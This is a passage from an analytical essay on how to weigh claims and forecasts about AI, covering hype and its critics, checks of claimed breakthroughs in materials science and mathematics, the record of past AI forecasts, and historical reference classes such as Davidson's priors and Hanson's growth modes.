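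Bender and Hanna are mainly concerned about harm to people who trust claims about AI. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man in 2017 after Facebook's software mistranslated "good morning" as a threat. A lawyer filed a brief in 2023 that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. In 2022, Meta withdrew Galactica, a model it had promoted for writing scientific articles, after three days because it produced fake citations. These are good examples of overselling, but they are less useful for judging what AI can do now because they all date from 2023 or earlier. Another case, the formula that assigned British school-leavers their grades in 2020, has almost no bearing on modern AI because it mainly used their schools' past results. Bender and Hanna also describe the idea that AI is about to do science as hype, but results in mathematics in 2026 have made part of that judgement out of date.

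Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, treats "artificial intelligence" as a brand. John McCarthy and colleagues introduced the term in a 1955 request for funding, and researchers have since applied it to very different techniques. In the 1980s, commercial excitement centred on programs that followed rules written by experts, while today's models learn from examples. The shared name makes people more likely to carry their expectations from one technique to another. Sceptics do this as much as enthusiasts, even though the failure of a rule-based system in 1985 is weak evidence about a neural network in 2026. Haigh also argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023) that the field kept growing during the 1970s, when it had supposedly collapsed. Galanos likewise finds the image of AI "winters" misleading.

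Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, instead faults the critics. In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), he describes *criti-hype*, in which critics accept a company's claims about its product without question and add only that the results will be terrible. For example, someone who warns that targeted advertising can control voters has accepted the advertising company's sales pitch. Such criticism can distract from more ordinary problems, and academics have an incentive to produce it because funders pay for research on the dangers of fashionable technologies.

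Vinsel objects to warnings that rest on untested claims. This objection is awkward for warnings that AI could destroy humanity, because they presuppose an extremely powerful product, and a company that calls its own model dangerous may also be advertising it. Someone who tests what a model can do before warning about it isn't repeating hype.

### What a motive can and can't show

A financial interest does not make a claim false. What it does is reduce how much we learn from hearing the claim. By Bayes' rule,

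$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{statement, if the claim is true})}{P(\text{statement, if the claim is false})}.$$

Suppose we give a 30 percent chance that AI has sped up a company's research, and then its chief executive says that it has. If the executive would say so with 95 percent probability if it were true and 80 percent if it were false, the ratio of those probabilities is only 1.19, and the chance rises to 34 percent. The statement barely supports the claim, but it doesn't count against it. UUNET would probably have spoken of explosive growth whether or not it was happening, and in 1996 the statement would have been true.

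A statement that goes against a company's interests can be much stronger evidence than one that serves them. If a company would admit to a problem 50 percent of the time when the problem exists, and 5 percent of the time when it doesn't, an admission is 10 times as likely when the problem is real. Someone who had put the chance of the problem at 30 percent would then raise it to 81 percent.

AI companies sometimes publish unwelcome findings. Google DeepMind, for example, reported no significant speed-up, though that finding was also convenient for a company releasing a new model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, weeks before its planned release. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short in tests of whether it behaved as intended. Postponing a product costs money, so the decision is better evidence of real concern than an interview about the dangers of AI.

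Individual employees have taken risks too. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said he could keep them. He expects AI to advance even faster than most people in the industry do, and his forecast is hard to explain as an attempt to raise the share price. People inside the companies also disagree with one another. Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, doubts that a software-only singularity is near.

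Many people outside the companies also expect rapid progress. Yoshua Bengio, an academic pioneer of neural networks, takes the prospect so seriously that in October 2026 he urged researchers who care about safety to leave the leading laboratories. Patel sells no AI models, though as a podcaster he benefits from having an exciting subject. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached it independently. Ten people who have all read the same company's report provide little more evidence than one, just as the Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission together provided no more than WorldCom.

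### Checking a claim

Odlyzko's arithmetic also applies to AI figures. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Two more years at that rate would bring revenue to about $10 trillion a year, roughly a third of the American economy, and a third year would make it about as large as the world economy. So the growth rate must fall a long way within three years, and it has already begun to. If a trend would reach an impossible level within the forecast period, the forecaster should explain when it will slow.

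It also helps to find out exactly what someone measured and when. UUNET's capacity was a different measure from its traffic, just as the share of a company's code that AI writes is a different measure from the speed of its research. In March 2000 the chairman of the London Internet Exchange said that its traffic doubled about every hundred days, while figures on its website implied at least 180 days. UUNET's chief operating officer was still using the three-month figure that September, almost four years after the spurt had ended. A price or a doubling time for AI can go out of date just as easily.

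The next step is to trace the figure back to whoever first produced it. If several official reports took it from one company, they count as one source, however respectable they are. If it came from an independent group such as METR or Epoch AI, it matters how much of the group's data came from the companies it was studying.

Finally, it helps to check whether a forecast gives a date and a result that could prove it wrong. Legg's forecast of minimal AGI by 2028 does, because it comes with a test. Nothing that happens in 2028 could disprove a prediction that AI will "transform everything" over the coming years, because it gives no specific date or result.

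## How breakthrough claims and forecasts turned out

Specialists have checked many of the AI breakthroughs announced since 2023. Several of the early ones turned out to be overstated or wrong, while the best-known mathematical results of 2026 have held up. Whether a claim held up depended more on how easily people could check it than on who made it.

### Millions of crystals

When Google DeepMind announced GNoME's 2.2 million predicted crystals in November 2023, it called them "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". A crystal counts as stable if its atoms can't lower their energy by rearranging themselves into other crystals. If $E$ is its energy per atom, the test is whether

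$$E - \min \sum_i w_i E_i \le 0,$$

where the $E_i$ are the energies per atom of rival crystals and the $w_i$ are the shares of the atoms that would go into each. The minimum covers every mixture with the same elements in the same proportions. All 2.2 million crystals passed against those already known. But each new crystal is also a rival to the others, and after the researchers compared them all, only about 381,000 still counted as stable.

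In a 2024 paper in *Chemistry of Materials*, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two chemists at the University of California, examined samples of the shorter list. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were slight variations on known compounds, and others contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which made them impractical for products. The chemists expected the list to contain some strikingly new compounds but had not found any. Google DeepMind stood by its paper, which claimed only that the crystals were stable according to its calculations, although the publicity had suggested a good deal more.

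About twenty months after the critique, the slides for Mokyr's Nobel lecture still gave the 2.2 million figure, but not the smaller number or the chemists' objections.

A second paper, published on the same day as GNoME's, described the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where robots mix powders, bake them and examine the products with X-rays. The researchers reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reviewed each product and concluded in *PRX Energy* (2024) that none was new.

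About two-thirds of the A-Lab's reported new compounds were probably already known. The calculations used to choose the targets assume that each kind of atom has its own place in the crystal. In a furnace, similar atoms often swap places at random, which gives a disordered compound that chemists may have known for decades. Its X-ray pattern can look much like the predicted one, and the A-Lab's software accepted the match. The A-Lab team conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an automated laboratory can do.

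Then an economics paper seemed to show that AI was already helping materials scientists in industry. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, reported that among 1,018 scientists at one company, those who received an AI tool discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents. Two leading MIT economists praised the paper. Readers could not check the numbers because the company was unnamed and the data were confidential. MIT reviewed the paper after a computer scientist raised questions about it, and announced in May 2025 that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The paper is therefore not evidence either way on whether AI helps materials scientists.

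### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (Fortune, 2025). Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution (The Decoder). GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers that he had missed. OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts.

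A month later, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) accurately described the same work as finding published solutions to ten problems and partial progress on ten more. Finding these results was still useful because the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open and the literature on them is badly scattered.

Within three months of the episode, an AI system solved Erdős problem #728. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), it was the first such problem that an AI system solved on its own with no earlier solution in the literature. A forum member known as KoishiChan, who had often found old solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched for one and found none. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problem as minor and within reach of known methods. An AI solution to problem #397 from the same month turned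 out to answer a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes another case in which supposedly open problems had already been solved. A Google DeepMind study ran an AI system on 700 problems marked "open". The system addressed 13, eight of which already had published solutions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) used a stricter test in September. It selected 68 open problems in advance for difficulty and interest, allowed $300 of computing for each, and required a proof that a computer could check. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. At $300 per problem, that works out at about $10,000 per solution, a low price for a result worth a paper in a leading journal.

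### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On 6 October, OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems, about 9 percent of the roughly 4,000 it had given to an unreleased model. OpenAI reports in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that a result took, on average, about three hours of the computing behind its ChatGPT Pro service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 percent.

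About 42 percent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI cautioned that some of the others "could have issues", according to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level.

One result concerned the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and runs inside every mobile phone and MRI scanner. From $n$ samples $x_0, \dots, x_{n-1}$ it computes

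$$X_k = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} x_j\,e^{-2\pi i jk/n}$$

for each of $n$ frequencies $k$. Doing this directly takes about $n^2$ steps, or a trillion for a million samples. The fast Fourier transform, published in 1965, takes about $n \log_2 n$, or 20 million. Nobody had found a method whose number of steps grows more slowly than $n \log n$.

OpenAI's October algorithm needs about $n(\log n)^{0.9999999999999}$ steps, "give or take some 9's", as the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse*. By this formula, it would save far less than one step on a million samples compared with $n\log n$. On 24 November OpenAI proved the full answer for the standard model of such calculations, which is about $n\sqrt{\log n}$ steps, or roughly 4.5 million for a million samples.

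The result has almost no practical use so far. Maier points out in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) that the model counts only additions and multiplications, while real programs spend most of their time moving data. Even a perfect implementation could be only four or five times faster at this size. The more surprising half of the proof shows that no method of this kind can do better. Researchers had been trying to prove such a limit without special restrictions since the 1970s.

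On the same day, OpenAI proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two large square tables of numbers, called matrices, grows as about $n^{9/4}$, where $n$ is the number of rows. The method taught in schools takes about $n^3$ steps, and Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to 2.81 in the late 1960s. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the true exponent was 2. So AI has overturned an expert consensus as well as confirming what experts already believed.

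The Riemann hypothesis was proved in two steps. The hypothesis is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the zeros at $-2, -4, -6$ and so on. In October OpenAI's model proved that the real part of a zero is never above 7/8. The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, said nobody had imagined proving so much without proving the whole hypothesis. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the whole hypothesis six weeks after OpenAI's result.

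### Checking a proof and checking a material

A Lean proof contains everything needed to check it. A small program called the kernel checks the proof mechanically, accepting a step only if it follows, by one of a few fixed rules, from the axioms or from something already accepted. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker processed all 1,468,418 definitions and results in the file in 3 minutes 15 seconds, and that another took 27 minutes 42 seconds.

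People couldn't do this by hand. If each of those entries had one chance in a million of containing an unnoticed error, the chance that the whole file was sound would be

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}468{,}418} = 0.23.$$

At ten pages a day, a referee would need 68 years just to read the 250,000 pages of the written version.

The checkers could contain mistakes, so people test them too. Maier describes a blogger who rebuilt OpenAI's Fourier proof on a home computer in about four hours, then changed the exponent in the theorem from 1/2 to 1/3. The software correctly rejected the altered version. The Lean and Mathlib communities also used two checkers that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

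A person has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because a computer can't. The statement is usually short: the Riemann hypothesis takes one line of Lean, and specialists had agreed on the wording before anyone had a proof.

Researchers have to make a new material, identify what they made, and test whether it is useful. At the A-Lab's pace of 58 attempts in 17 days, trying all 381,000 of GNoME's stable crystals would take about 300 years. A hundred such laboratories could do it in three years, but more robots wouldn't have settled the dispute over the A-Lab, which was about what the X-ray patterns meant.

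In medicine, some of the waiting is unavoidable. A Swedish trial called MASAI began testing AI in breast screening in April 2021. The researchers had to wait two years after each examination to see which cancers the screening had missed, so they didn't publish the main result until early 2026.

In mathematics, people can check finished claims quickly, and developers also rely on quick checks to train their models. Materials science and medicine lack quick checks for either purpose, so AI's results in mathematics are weaker evidence about its abilities in those fields than they look.

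### Forecasts that expected too much

In 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music. Garvey (2018) argues in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* that the predictions helped persuade the American defence department to fund AI. At the time, the mathematician Richard Bellman called the predictions "magnificent" but "not scientific writing".

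IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years later than predicted. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, which arguably fulfils the second prediction after a similar delay. Simon made a broader forecast in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* in 1965, writing that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. That deadline passed 41 years ago, and the best models of November 2026 still fell short of what Epoch AI expects of its own staff.

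Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a Toronto audience in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though it might take ten. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55 percent since his remark, to more than 400. Deena Mousa (2025) found in *Works in Progress* that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that radiologists' average pay had risen to $520,000.

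Hinton's 2016 forecast was more accurate about the technology than about its effect on radiologists' jobs. In the Swedish trial, screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers and reduced the work of reading scans by 44 percent. But Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images and the rest on other tasks, such as talking to patients and other doctors. If AI reduced all reading by 44 percent, it would save about 16 percent of a radiologist's time (0.36 × 0.44), and a few years' growth in the number of scans would offset that saving. Hinton told the *Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

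Driverless cars arrived later than their developers predicted. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with a few cars and an employee in each.

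In February 2026 Waymo reported 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Robotaxis are now a real industry, but Americans make more than 500 million car trips a day, so Waymo supplied about one in 10,000 of them.

Part of the delay came from the difficulty of showing that the cars were safe. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car had the same death rate $p$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a death would be $(1-p)^n$. To be 95 percent confident that the car is at least as safe, a developer needs that chance to fall to 5 percent, so

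$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} = 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock published this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), and estimated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take about twelve and a half years. Injuries are much commoner than deaths, so they give an answer sooner. By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver, and the company calculated that they had 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers on the same roads.

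### Forecasts that expected too little

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting world events. One question asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. On average, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance of it happening by the end of 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6 percent.

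*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that in July 2025 an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, although the markers were former medallists hired by OpenAI. The olympiad's own markers gave a Google DeepMind model the same score.

An event with a 2.3 percent chance should happen about once in 43 times, so one miss proves little. But the tournament also included questions on three AI benchmarks, and progress on those was faster than expected too. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10 percent, and the experts about 25 percent. Over the whole tournament, which also covered other subjects, the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters.

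In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would achieve on several tests by June 2022. Two of the forecasts were too low. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the forecasters expected 12.7 percent and the actual score was 50.3 percent. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, they expected 57.1 percent and the score was 67.5 percent. They were too optimistic about one test, which measured how well image-recognition systems resist deliberate attempts to fool them. They expected 70.4 percent and the score was 66.6 percent.

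Even people close to the field were surprised in 2026. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that a dinner guest asked him, the night before the proof, whether AI was still several years from proving the hypothesis. He advised the guest not to be sure.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a rare example of a detailed scenario with dates. In the scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and then takes over AI research. This was not quite their central forecast, since Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028. When they graded their predictions for 2025, they found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. For example, the best score on a standard programming test reached 85 percent by mid-2025 in the scenario, but the actual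 best score was still just below 75 percent in August. At that pace, the 23 months from publication to superhuman programmers would become 35, moving the date to about March 2028.

The scenario's predictions for 2026 look more accurate. It predicts that in late 2026, AI will double the speed at which the leading company improves its algorithms. METR estimated in October that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which is very close to the prediction, but the estimate is uncertain and METR was measuring the models' overall ability. Google DeepMind reported no such acceleration that month, so the scenario fits one company at most. Its most important predictions are about 2027, and nobody can check them yet.

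### Studies of forecast accuracy

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made the first large collection of AI forecasts for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It contained 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, and found no support for it.

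Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predictions about AI looked the same as everyone else's. Katja Grace of AI Impacts showed in 2016 that they had misread a column in the published data. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and nothing in the data recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction, but people still repeat the original claim. AI Impacts also found that the dates predicted for AI in public statements were roughly a decade earlier than those in surveys, perhaps because people who expect AI soon are more eager to say so.

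Armstrong later organised volunteers to check the roughly one hundred predictions for 2019 in Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book. They judged about a quarter true or partly true and about two-thirds false or partly false. Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, from the same book, had been considerably more accurate.

Sarma and colleagues note that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median forecast for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Such large revisions in one year suggest that many respondents had expected too little progress and did not hold their dates firmly.

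An older survey by Grace and colleagues is more useful because some of its forecasts can now be checked. In 2016 they asked 352 AI researchers when AI would be able to do particular tasks. The median forecast was 2026 for writing a good high-school history essay, which ChatGPT could do by 2023, and 2050 for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition. In 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best student scored 90. But the same researchers expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by 2022, and robots still can't do this at the end of 2026.

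### Is ability early and use late?

Many people summarise this record by saying that AI develops abilities sooner than expected but is adopted later than expected. Radiology fits this pattern well enough, and so does Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, *What 2026 looks like*, which was much more accurate about technology than about society.

The first half of the rule fails for the early decades, since the machines Simon predicted arrived about thirty years late. It also fails for physical tasks such as driving and laundry, where forecasters have continued to expect too much. It holds mainly for forecasts made since about 2016 about work with words, code or mathematics, especially where a computer can check the answer.

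New technologies do not always come into use late. People took up ChatGPT faster than they had taken up the personal computer or the internet, and Modis's estimate of internet use was too low. Use comes late mainly where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals and on roads, or where people have to reorganise their work.

Even this narrower pattern rests on few independent cases. The forecasts for MATH, MMLU, the olympiad and the Putnam were all wrong because language models improved faster than people expected, so they are closer to one error than four. The famous failures are also a biased sample, because people remember Hinton's and Musk's failed forecasts and forget the ones that were roughly right. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts for anyone to judge how far to trust the next one.

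## Whether past technologies are a guide to AI

Forecasters have few resolved forecasts to learn from, so they often choose a set of similar past cases, known as a *reference class*, and use its typical outcome as their forecast. The forecast depends heavily on which cases they choose.

Fink and colleagues' data on how long technologies take to reach other countries give very different forecasts for AI, depending on which technology it is compared to. Counting from ChatGPT's launch in 2022 and using their average delays, AI would reach the average country in 2141 if it spread like steam and motor ships, 2071 if like electricity, 2036 if like the personal computer and 2028 if like the internet. ChatGPT spread within months, so all four delays are probably too long.

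No statistical rule determines which past cases AI should be compared with. AI is software, a general-purpose technology and a long-standing research goal, and it may become a substitute for human labour. Each description suggests different comparisons.

### Seventy years without AGI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, treated AGI as an ambitious research project. Davidson asked what chance of AGI by the end of 2036 someone should give if they had been in isolation since 1956, when the field began, and had heard only how much effort went into AI research and that nobody had built AGI.

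Davidson starts from the *rule of succession*, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated with the sunrise. Suppose the sun has a fixed but unknown chance $p$ of rising each day, and that every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. After $N$ sunrises in a row, the chance of another is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{N+1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{N}\,dp} = \frac{N+1}{N+2}.$$

For AGI, each year without success takes the place of a sunrise. After 64 such years, at the end of 2020, the chance of another was 65/66. The chance of sixteen more was

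$$\frac{65}{66} \times \frac{66}{67} \times \dots \times \frac{80}{81} = \frac{65}{81} = 0.80,$$

which leaves a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejects this answer because the same rule would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance within the first ten. Counting months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99 percent, although nothing about the research has changed.

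The remedy is to start with a more sensible chance of success in the first year, $1/F$. In the simplest version, after $n$ years of failure, the chance of success within the next $m$ years is

$$\frac{m}{F-1+n+m}.$$

Laplace's rule is the case $F = 2$. Davidson's central choice is $F = 300$, which gives $16/379$, or 4 percent.

The choice of $F$ again depends on reference classes. One of Davidson's classes is ambitious technologies that a scientific field is explicitly trying to build, and his 11 examples took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out unfinished projects, so the true typical time is probably longer. Another class is developments that transform work and society, which are rare. Davidson settled on a range of 100 to 1,000 for $F$ but called all the arguments for it fairly weak.

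He also tried other measures of effort, such as counting each fixed percentage increase in compute as one attempt. By that measure, the years after 2020 contain many attempts because developers were expanding compute quickly. The table gives his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036.

| What counts as an attempt | $F = 1{,}000$ | $F = 300$ | $F = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
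| Growth in total research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

$F$ always refers to the first calendar year, and Davidson converts it for the other two rows. After averaging over such versions and allowing a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated about an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent, and a 20 percent chance by 2100.

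The calculation suggests that decades of failure are only weak evidence against AGI soon, contrary to a common sceptical argument, unless one had expected AGI to be easy. With $F = 300$, 64 years of failure lower the next year's chance of success only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Davidson concludes that anyone who gives a probability much below 5 percent must have thought from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

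But the calculation also leaves out what most people now consider the best evidence. Updating the calendar-year version to the end of 2026 lowers the probability from 4 percent to $10/379$, or 2.6 percent. Those six years included ChatGPT and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the formula accounts only for the failure to build AGI and the shorter time remaining. Davidson listed this among the weaknesses of his approach.

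His 8 percent is a starting point, to be updated with evidence about AI itself. By Bayes' rule, raising it to 50 percent requires evidence that is 11.5 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. People who agree about the history can still disagree about whether the AI results of 2026 are evidence that strong.

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, which explains the method, called it "useless" because a "first trial" of AGI has no clear meaning. Davidson's results don't depend much on treating research as a series of identical attempts. When he instead modelled it as several steps that researchers must complete in order, the two models' yearly chances were within a factor of two of each other after a few decades. The commenter is right that there is no good way to measure the chance of success in 1956.

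### Foragers, farmers and factories

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output going back two million years. Most people lived near subsistence for most of that time, so economists can estimate early output from population. Hanson's preferred model has three *growth modes*, each with its own steady doubling time.

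| Mode | Doubling time of world output | When it became the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and foraging | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 (projected) |

To combine an old mode $x$ with a new mode $y$, he used

$$\left(x^a + y^a\right)^{1/a}.$$

The closer $a$ is to zero, the more gradual the change from one mode to the next. The best fit was 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. It was 0.094 for the change to industry, where the two modes helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories. The slow change to industry explains why output was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote.

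Output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a new mode of production sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At the slower end of that range, it would grow nearly seven million-fold in a year.

Hanson's other model fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent compared with 1.7 percent. It sums four exponential curves, the last two with doubling times of 58 and 15 years. Applying the model's past speed-ups to the next change gives a doubling time of between about 18 days and four years. Forecasts based on the same reference class, past growth modes, therefore differ widely depending on whether the arrival of industry is modeled as one step or two.

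The dates are even less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as the earlier modes, Hanson's preferred model implied that the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave dates from 2032 to 2162. When Hanson refitted both models using only data up to 1900, the simpler one predicted a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century and his preferred model predicted a 22-fold rise. The actual rise was 37-fold.

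Growth since 2000 has not matched the preferred model either. The model implied that growth would keep speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years, but the world economy has grown by about 3.5 percent a year, which doubles it every 20 years.

Forecasts based on long-run curves have been wrong before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. Hanson's model of successive growth modes does not predict infinite growth, but he based it on only two changes of mode and had only two data points before 10,000 BC. In the abstract of another version, Hanson writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

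One can accept the general point without the curves. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* argues that growth has clearly been much faster since the Industrial Revolution than before it, whether it accelerated continuously or shifted from one growth mode to another. In Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson uses this to support what he calls an ignorance perspective, which holds that if we don't know why growth sped up in the past, we should give some probability to its speeding up again. Growth has been fairly steady over the past century, but there has been at least one enormous increase in the growth rate in the past ten thousand years.

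A sceptic can answer that history contains no mechanism for the next break. AI that replaces human labour would supply one, because machines could then build more machines. Let $K$ be the stock of machines, including computers that run AI, and suppose that it grows according to

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = cK^{\alpha},$$

where $c$ is a constant. If $\alpha$ is 1, the stock grows at a steady percentage rate. Above 1 it reaches infinity at a finite date, and below 1 its percentage growth slows. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that forecasts of explosive growth balance on this knife edge, because diminishing returns eventually win if $\alpha$ is even slightly below 1.

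That is true in the long run but matters less for a forecast that covers decades. With $\alpha = 0.95$, a thousandfold increase in $K$ divides its growth rate by only $1000^{0.05}$, or about 1.4. An economy that began by doubling its machines every year would still be growing very fast. A shortage of land, energy or people for the remaining jobs is a stronger objection, because it could push $\alpha$ well below 1. Steady growth in this equation also requires an $\alpha$ of exactly 1.

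### One revolution or several

The historian and novelist Ada Palmer thinks AI is part of the computer revolution rather than a new one. In *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026), an interview in the magazine Asterisk, Palmer says people in Silicon Valley ask whether they have lived through six revolutions on the scale of printing, ten years apart. Palmer answers that there has been one, the computer, and that the personal computer, the internet, the mobile phone, social media and generative AI are stages of it, just as pamphlets and newspapers were later stages of printing.

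Printing took time to become profitable. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird* summarises Palmer's account of how Johannes Gutenberg went bankrupt in the 1450s, then the bank that foreclosed on him went bankrupt, and so did his apprentices. Paper was expensive, and a printer had to pay for a whole batch of books before selling any.

Palmer's view makes the long history of computers relevant to AI, but it doesn't imply that AI will be slow. The first general-purpose electronic computers date from the mid-1940s, about eighty years ago. Eighty years after Gutenberg's press, Europe was in the middle of the Reformation, which Martin Luther's printed pamphlets had helped to spread. The later stages of a revolution can be its most disruptive, as they were for electric motors in factories. They can also be quick, because they build on what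 the earlier stages produced.

The writer Ken Liu, interviewed with Palmer, says customer service was a respected profession forty years ago, but companies gradually turned it into reading from scripts. After that, replacing a person with a language model was fairly easy. In this case, companies had made much of the complementary investment before the technology existed.

The economic historian Adam Tooze distrusts the habit of looking for precedents. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) argues that people facing an uncertain situation reach for a historical story whose ending they already know, usually a reassuring one. People who draw a comparison with the nuclear arms race, for example, know that governments avoided a nuclear war. That comfort makes them underestimate both the danger and how new the situation may be.

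Tooze's main example is the comparison of AI with the Manhattan Project. This old comparison hides an important difference in how the two are funded. The American government paid for the atomic bomb and could have stopped at any time without causing a stock-market crash. Private investors and lenders pay for much of AI, so stopping it could do serious financial damage.

Speculative finance isn't new, though, since it also funded Britain's railways in the 1840s. Tooze allows for this by suggesting that the present may be a new "mash-up" of familiar elements. If so, several partial precedents would be more useful than one. Not all analogies are comforting. In the 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors took over their work.

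### Mokyr's two statements

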